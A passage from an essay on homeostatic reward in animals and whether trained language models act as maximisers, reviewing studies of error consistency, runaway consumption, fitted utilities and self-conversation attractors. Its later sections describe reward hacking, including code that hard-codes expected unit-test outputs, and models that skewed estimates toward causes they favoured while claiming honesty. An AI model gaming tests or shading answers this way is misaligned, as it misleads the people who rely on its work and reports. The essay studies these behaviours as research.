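Kacelnik and Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, found a problem with the method used to show this switch. To keep the feeding rate fixed, the experimenters made the birds wait longer after a large reward. The risky dish therefore varied in waiting time as well as in seeds, and animals generally prefer variable waits. The waits per seed were twice as long for the hungriest birds as for the best-fed ones, so they may have influenced the hungry birds' choices more. The longer waits also meant that choosing the risky dish couldn't raise a bird's total intake, so if the birds were following a survival rule, it must have been one that works in the wild but didn't help them in the aviary.

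Caraco and colleagues avoided this problem in 1990 by changing the temperature instead of the feeding rate. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between a guaranteed four seeds and an equal chance of getting one or seven. They preferred the risky option at 1 degree, when they needed more energy, and the safe one at 19 degrees.

The pattern is less reliable across other species and methods. In the 59 studies Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed, animals most often avoided risk when the amount of food varied, and were sometimes indifferent. Their energy budget made a difference in only some of the studies. When the delay varied, they always preferred risk.

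This difference between amounts and delays may come from how animals perceive quantities. If they judge amounts by ratios, four seeds are four times as good as one, but seven are less than twice as good as four, so the risky dish seems worse. With delays, the same distortion makes the variable option seem better, because animals prefer shorter delays. But this explanation doesn't predict that a bird will switch preference when it gets hungrier, and Kacelnik and Bateson concluded that no single theory explained all the results. In a later review covering hummingbirds and starlings, Bateson (2002) argued that researchers need to consider both the psychology of a choice and its consequences for fitness.

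The switch is also a problem for homeostatic reinforcement learning in its standard form. If drive is the square of the deficit, a bird 10 seeds short has an expected drive of 36 after choosing four seeds and 45 after choosing the gamble. For a bird 20 seeds short, the figures are 256 and 265. The gamble is worse by 9 in both cases, so the bird should choose the four seeds however hungry it is. Keramati and Gutkin present this aversion to risk as a success of the theory, but the cold juncos preferred the gamble. To predict their behaviour, drive would have to fall faster as the bird approached the amount it needed, or fall all at once when the bird reached it.

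### One number or several needs

Juechems and Summerfield (2019) argue in *Where does value come from?* that animals have to work out for themselves what an outcome is worth, because the world does not provide rewards the way a video game awards points. An apple, for example, provides only a taste, which the animal must then value. They propose that people and animals keep track of several goals, each with its own set point, and act to get closer to those set points. For people, these goals could include financial security or professional status. As evidence, they cite New York taxi drivers who went home once they had earned a target sum, even on busy days when they could easily have earned more.

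In one brain-imaging experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned them two units. Their choices depended on both the size of each offer and which animal they were short of. Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals.

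Anyone trying to maximise their earnings in this game would also have balanced the lions and elephants, so the choices alone don't favour the set-point theory. The brain activity is slightly better evidence, since it didn't follow the financial return alone. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that paying people in a single currency limits what the experiment can show. They also accept that some behaviour, such as eating dessert when full, may not involve a set point, and that they don't know how people acquire their goals.

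Their theory still combines the distances into one number before the animal chooses. Hamidi and Deacon accept that a fixed drive function can do this, so having many needs doesn't by itself rule out a scalar reward. They object that needs with lethal limits are constraints, like the limit on risk in their foraging example. They add that different dopamine neurons respond to errors about different features of a reward, and that several separate pathways carry information about the body to the dopamine system.

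We should expect separate signals whether the brain never combines its needs or combines them at a later stage. Juechems and Summerfield themselves mention recordings of single cells that respond to a drink's value regardless of its taste. In simulations cited by Hamidi and Deacon and by Yoshida and colleagues, agents with a separate learner for each need coped better with a changing world than agents with one combined reward. This suggests that keeping needs separate has an advantage, but not that animals do so.

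Evolutionary biologists offer fitness as another candidate for the single number. Okasha argues that we can treat an organism as pursuing one overall goal only if its traits evolved because they contribute to the same thing, a condition he calls unity of purpose. This condition usually holds, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their genes. But some male fruit flies carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy sperm carrying a Y, which spreads those genes and lowers the fly's fertility. And an ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening, where a sheep is likely to eat it, because the parasite needs to get into a sheep.

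Even where unity of purpose holds, fitness explains why an animal has its needs, but the animal cannot detect it. A junco can sense hunger and cold, but not its expected number of descendants. Hamidi and Deacon would add that natural selection often keeps whatever is good enough to survive, so it need not produce animals that maximise fitness. A reward that depends on the state of the body is a better candidate than fitness for the quantity an animal's choices maximise, though it may not explain all of those choices.

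### Observations that would separate the readings

Testing animals with very large meals would help to distinguish regulation from maximising intake. If drive is the square of the deficit, then for an animal 4 units short, a meal of 4 units is worth 16, a meal of 6 is worth 12 and a meal of 8 is worth nothing. Theories that multiply the amount of food by hunger predict instead that value keeps rising with meal size. Tasty food complicates this test, because Keramati and Gutkin explain overeating by adding a bonus for taste. Unless experimenters measure that bonus separately, their theory could fit almost any amount of overeating.

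A sudden cut in rations could show whether an animal aims for a set point or only tries to stay above a lower limit. Suppose a rat gets 1 gram of food for each press of a lever, and the experimenter reduces this to 0.125 grams. Keramati and Gutkin predict that the rat will wait for its usual interval, find that one press is no longer enough, and press rapidly until it is back at its set point. It will then settle into a steady rate. In older models, where the animal acts only when it falls below a limit, the rate rises to its new level without a burst.

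Experimenters could test whether needs share a common scale by varying hunger and thirst separately and measuring how much food an animal will give up for a sip of water. If one drive function governs the animal's choices, that function should fit the exchange rates at every combination of hunger and thirst. If the need for water becomes an absolute constraint near lethal dehydration, no amount of food should make up for missing water at that point.

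An experimenter could test for a limit on risk like the one in Hamidi and Deacon's example by offering an animal a rich but dangerous feeding place, a poor but safe one, and a lottery between the two. A strict preference for the lottery would count against any fixed utility function. Alternating between the two places wouldn't be enough to show this preference, because an animal gets less hungry as it eats and may want to check whether conditions have changed. The animal would have to make only one choice a day and be in the same condition each time. In almost every experiment, Caraco's juncos took some food from the dish they liked less. He suspected that they were checking it for changes, but couldn't rule out that they were eating from both dishes to get the level of risk they preferred.

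## Whether trained AI systems behave like maximisers

Experimenters can return a language model to exactly the same condition and offer it the same choice thousands of times, which Caraco could not do with a junco. A language model is a program that learns to continue text and then gets further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its replies still vary, because it picks each word partly at random. Researchers can therefore check whether a model that fails makes the same mistake every time, as a maximiser with the wrong goal might, or a different one each time.

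### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely individual results scatter around their average. Suppose a designer wants the cart to stop at 5 metres. If it always stops at 6, bias² is 1 and variance is 0. If it stops at 4 half the time and at 6 the other half, bias² is 0 and variance is 1. The average squared error is 1 in both cases, but the share that comes from variance, which Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

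The version of error-incoherence for multiple-choice questions is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose half of a model's runs give the right answer a probability of 90% and the other half give it 10%. The error for each run is −ln of that probability. It averages 1.20, with 0.69 from bias and 0.51 from variance, so error-incoherence, the share from variance, is 42%. If every run gave the right answer a probability of 10%, the average error would be 2.30, all from bias, and error-incoherence would be 0%.

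Hägele and colleagues tested the Qwen3 family of open models and three leading models from the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks included questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, as well as repairs to real software, which they scored by running unit tests. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

The Anthropic hot mess paper found that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Because harder questions take longer, the paper also compared shorter and longer answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this pattern could come from the questions, because a long argument can plausibly reach more of the available answers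 than a short one. If so, the pattern would still help predict errors but would reveal little about the models.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even when bias² and variance both shrink. For example, if bias² falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and variance from 0.5 to 0.3, the total error falls from 1 to 0.4, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%.

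In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected that the paper's abstract emphasised cases where larger models were less consistent. In the Gemma 3 model family, larger models were more consistent on four of five groups of questions. One of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and in its revised summary, the team reports an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence.

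Newer models also fail inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gives models 136 families of tasks, each with four similar prompts. If failures on similar prompts were unrelated, Gemini 4 Carbon would reliably solve all four in 77.4% of families, and it did so in 80.5%. Failing one prompt is therefore only weak evidence that a model will fail a similar one. But different models tend to fail on the same prompt within a family, so these failures are not pure chance. They might count as bias if an experimenter kept repeating that prompt, but as variance if the experimenter varied the wording.

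### Rare systems and trained ones

Hägele and colleagues argue that we should expect language models to be inconsistent because they are dynamical systems, which do not optimise anything unless training makes them. They add that systems that optimise a fixed loss are "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would almost certainly not be one.

The cart shows how much this depends on fixing the loss in advance. Its control law has a stiffness *k* and a damping *d*, and only one pair, 1 and 1.414, minimises the integral of *y*² + *a*². A single point has no area, so the optimisers of that loss have measure zero. But a law minimises some loss of the kind Kalman considered whenever *d*² is at least 2*k*, which happens a third of the time if we pick *k* and *d* uniformly at random between 0 and 2. The share is probably far smaller for complicated systems, but the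 fear is that an AI will optimise some unintended objective, and many objectives would justify that fear.

Rarity also matters less when something is searching for the rare thing. The square root of 2 is one number among infinitely many, yet Flint's program gets close to it within a few steps. RobertM makes the same point by quoting Claude Opus 4.5's reply that systems that produce grammatical English are also measure zero. One of the paper's authors answered that this was the point, since almost every useful property takes work to train. That seems right, but it means we can't tell from rarity whether training will produce an optimiser. We have to look at what training rewards and what systems it produces.

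To test this directly, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to copy the steps of an optimiser moving down a bowl-shaped function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. RobertM objects that the smaller models missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. The training examples also all pointed to the bottom of the bowl, so unlike the maze where every door was red, they gave the models no other goal to learn by mistake.

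### Whether inconsistent errors rule out a goal

A system can pursue one goal perfectly and still get the highest possible score for error-incoherence. The maximiser cart drives to the station at 2 metres or the one at 8, depending on which way a shove sends it. Suppose its designer wanted it to stop at 5 metres, and shoves come equally often from each side. Its average stopping place is 5, so bias² is 0, variance is 9 and error-incoherence is 1, even though the cart made the best choice for its own goal every time. As another example, a commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that in many games the best strategy is to choose moves at random.

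Conversely, a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. RobertM also pointed out that the measure ignores the size of errors. An author replied that inconsistent failures would still be less worrying, because a wrong goal would not persist across copies of a model or over time. This is reassuring only if the goal itself changes from run to run, rather than just the route or the stopping place.

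The wider theory began with *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) by Sohl-Dickstein, later one of the paper's authors, who found that people judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent. A commenter replied that simple systems, such as a ball rolling downhill, are just easier to describe with a utility function. The commenter added that humans may be a mess, but they build roads and helicopters.

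Some variation may be harmless, as with the postures of Bernstein's blacksmiths. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) recorded 1,140 runs in which six models used software tools. The models usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details of their requests. Consistency in tool choice and order predicted success, while variation in the details did not. This looks like a target manifold, although nobody disturbed the runs to see which deviations the models would correct.

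*Claw-Eval* (2026) applied a disturbance by making up to 60% of calls to simulated online services fail or respond slowly. Models still usually completed a task at least once in three attempts, but they completed it all three times much less often. Part of this difference comes from how the two measures are calculated. If the chance of success in one attempt falls from 90% to 80%, the chance of at least one success in three falls only from 99.9% to 99.2%, while the chance of three successes falls from 73% to 51%. In attractor terms, the models often returned to the task after a disturbance, but not reliably.

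### From regulation to runaway consumption

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) tested whether language models could pursue the kind of homeostatic goal that Pihlakas considers safer. They ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each on every task, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model received the full history of its actions and rewards, then replied with one or two whole numbers.

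| Task | A good policy | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest a stock that regrows | Harvest steadily and leave enough to regrow | Claude took too much; GPT took too little and often repeated a cycle |
| Keep one variable near a target | Add to it when low and wait when high | Mostly succeeded |
| Keep two variables near their targets | Do the same for each | Sometimes raised one far beyond its target |
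| Divide ten units a step between two stores with diminishing returns | Keep the stores about equal | Tended to put everything into one store |

Many failures came after a long period of sensible behaviour. In one run of the two-variable task, GPT-4o mini kept both variables close to their targets for 41 steps, then raised one to over 200 units above its target. In another run, it raised a variable to almost 11,000 above its target of 100.

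Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these failures resemble those of a runaway optimiser, but the models were not maximising the rewards on offer. Near the end of the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini consumed 325 units in one step, which earned 325 points and incurred a penalty of about 110,000. In the task with two stores, one run of Claude 3.5 Haiku finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Leaving aside the penalty for imbalance, this earned about 254 points, whereas splitting the same amount evenly, with 615 in each store, would have earned about 337.

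One proposed explanation is self-imitation, in which a model continues the pattern of its own recent replies. The numbers fit this well. In the most extreme run, the requests included 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 in successive steps, and later 310, 315, 320 and 325. The instructions said the supply was unlimited, so a model trying to maximise consumption could have asked for a million units at once. Claude's divisions between the two stores went 6 and 4, 7 and 3, 8 and 2, 9 and 1, and soon settled at 10 and 0.

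Self-imitation could explain why runaway behaviour goes upwards, since requests can rise indefinitely but cannot fall below zero. These tasks don't require the history, so a simple test would be to show a model only the present state. If it then stopped consuming, the history would probably be the cause of the runaway behaviour.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose found the patterns by reading logs and do not report how often each occurred. Both models are also far weaker than current ones. The study still shows that giving a model a target range and penalising it for leaving that range does not guarantee that it will regulate anything.

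### Utility functions fitted to choices

The strongest evidence that language models resemble maximisers comes from their answers to questions about what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and modelled the chance of choosing *x* over *y* as

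P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

More capable models fitted this description better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with 25% if each choice were made by coin toss. The value they placed on a lottery was also closer to the average value of its prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time.

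GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later fit a consistent maximiser less well, because they followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. For example, an agent with such a curve might divide the value of a payment by 1 plus the delay in years. It would prefer $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, since 1,000 is more than 750. But it would prefer $1,500 in eleven years to $1,000 in ten, since 125 is more than 91. Adding ten years to both delays reverses the preference, which the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues rules out.

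The method also forces the model to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in different countries. Without a neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the researchers added a neutral option, it chose "No preference" for every pair. It may have been indifferent, had a preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes, or learned in training that this is the acceptable answer. Adding one life to one side, like the dollar added to the Fabergé egg, would help distinguish these explanations.

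Khan and colleagues also found that changing the order or format of survey answers often shifted models' opinions by more than the typical difference between countries. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that rewording trolley problems shifted models' answers by 69 to 100 percentage points. These findings make it risky to treat a fitted utility as a model's lasting value, but they don't refute the regularity found when questions are asked in one way.

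That regularity has held in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

### Preferences and effort

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it preferred. They asked each model to produce essays, translations and other texts for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. The outcome ranked high in the model's preferences in one version and low in the other. Judges who could not see the outcome preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

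The models had room to improve, since judges preferred their text 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for good performance. Plainly harmful outcomes also lowered quality, and texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause. A maximiser of the fitted utilities should have tried harder for any outcome it ranked highly, unless it treated the outcome as fictional or extra effort as no help in securing it.

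Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found that values do affect behaviour in other settings. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. In one example with a threshold of 40 million, a summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning showed its estimates falling from 54 million to 36 million, along with assurances that its answer was honest.

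When asked to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user, several models more often chose the activities they had rated higher, even when they had a tool for generating random numbers. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

This last result seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's. This may be because a donation or transfer depends directly on what the model does next, whereas winning a competition depends on rivals and judges. Differences between the models could also explain the conflict. Betley and colleagues describe many of the biases as small and do not assume that a model pursues the same values in every context. On this evidence, preferences influence what current models do, but a utility function fitted to their choices poorly predicts how hard they will work.

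### Conversations that end in the same place

Language models also show something like an attractor. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour and safety, describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given almost no instructions. In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, expressions of gratitude, emoji or silence.

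Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it emerged without intentional training. Its basin was fairly wide, since about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns even in automated safety tests that gave the model a particular task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

When the copies could end the conversation, however, they usually did so after about seven turns, before reaching that state. If it had been their goal, we would expect them to continue. The attractor therefore seems to be a state the conversation settles into when it has to continue, rather than a goal. But when Anthropic showed Claude the transcripts, Claude described the conversations as positive and recommended continuing them, which complicates this interpretation.

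Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the conversations to repeatedly copying a picture with AI, where a slight bias in each copy can build up. If each reply made spiritual language 20% more common, it would be about 3.6 times as common after seven replies and 237 times after 30. A small bias could then dominate a long conversation without the model representing the final state.

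Conversations between copies of later models still settle into attractors, but the content of those attractors has changed. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, which summarises Anthropic's tests of several models, 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 ended in bliss, the end state that made the phenomenon famous, but none did from the 4.5 generation onwards. 66% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shrank to single emoji, and 55% of those between copies of Claude Mythos Preview turned into circular discussions about being unable to stop.

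### Gaming the grader

Developers often train models on tasks that a program or another model grades. A model can then learn to raise its score in ways nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a programming task has ten unit tests, the model can write code that recognises the ten inputs and prints the expected outputs. This code passes every test without solving the problem.

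Hägele and colleagues could not have detected this in their software tasks, because they measured error as the distance from passing every test. A model that always cheated successfully would have had no error. They allow for the problem in theory by dividing bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers wanted. They think the second part was negligible in their tasks, but expect it to dominate wherever the objective is badly specified, since better models will make fewer errors of the other kinds. They therefore think reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

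Gaming is useful evidence about a model's objective because it shows what the model does when scoring highly and doing the task require different actions, as they would with the blue doors in the maze. A single trick might be only a habit. If a model finds unintended routes to a high score in many unfamiliar tasks, and adapts to keep scoring highly when the grading changes, then "maximises its score" predicts its behaviour better than "does the task". The runaway consumption in BioBlue does not fit this pattern, because it lowered the models' scores.

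Current models still have this problem. Betley and colleagues note that recent reports on Claude models describe high honesty overall, with exceptions related to the models' awareness of graders. They also tested coding agents as graders, giving them answers that all came from one language model but were labelled with the names of different ones. Every agent gave higher marks to answers attributed to more capable models. If developers used such a grader in training, a model could get more reward by sounding like a stronger one, even if its answers were no better.
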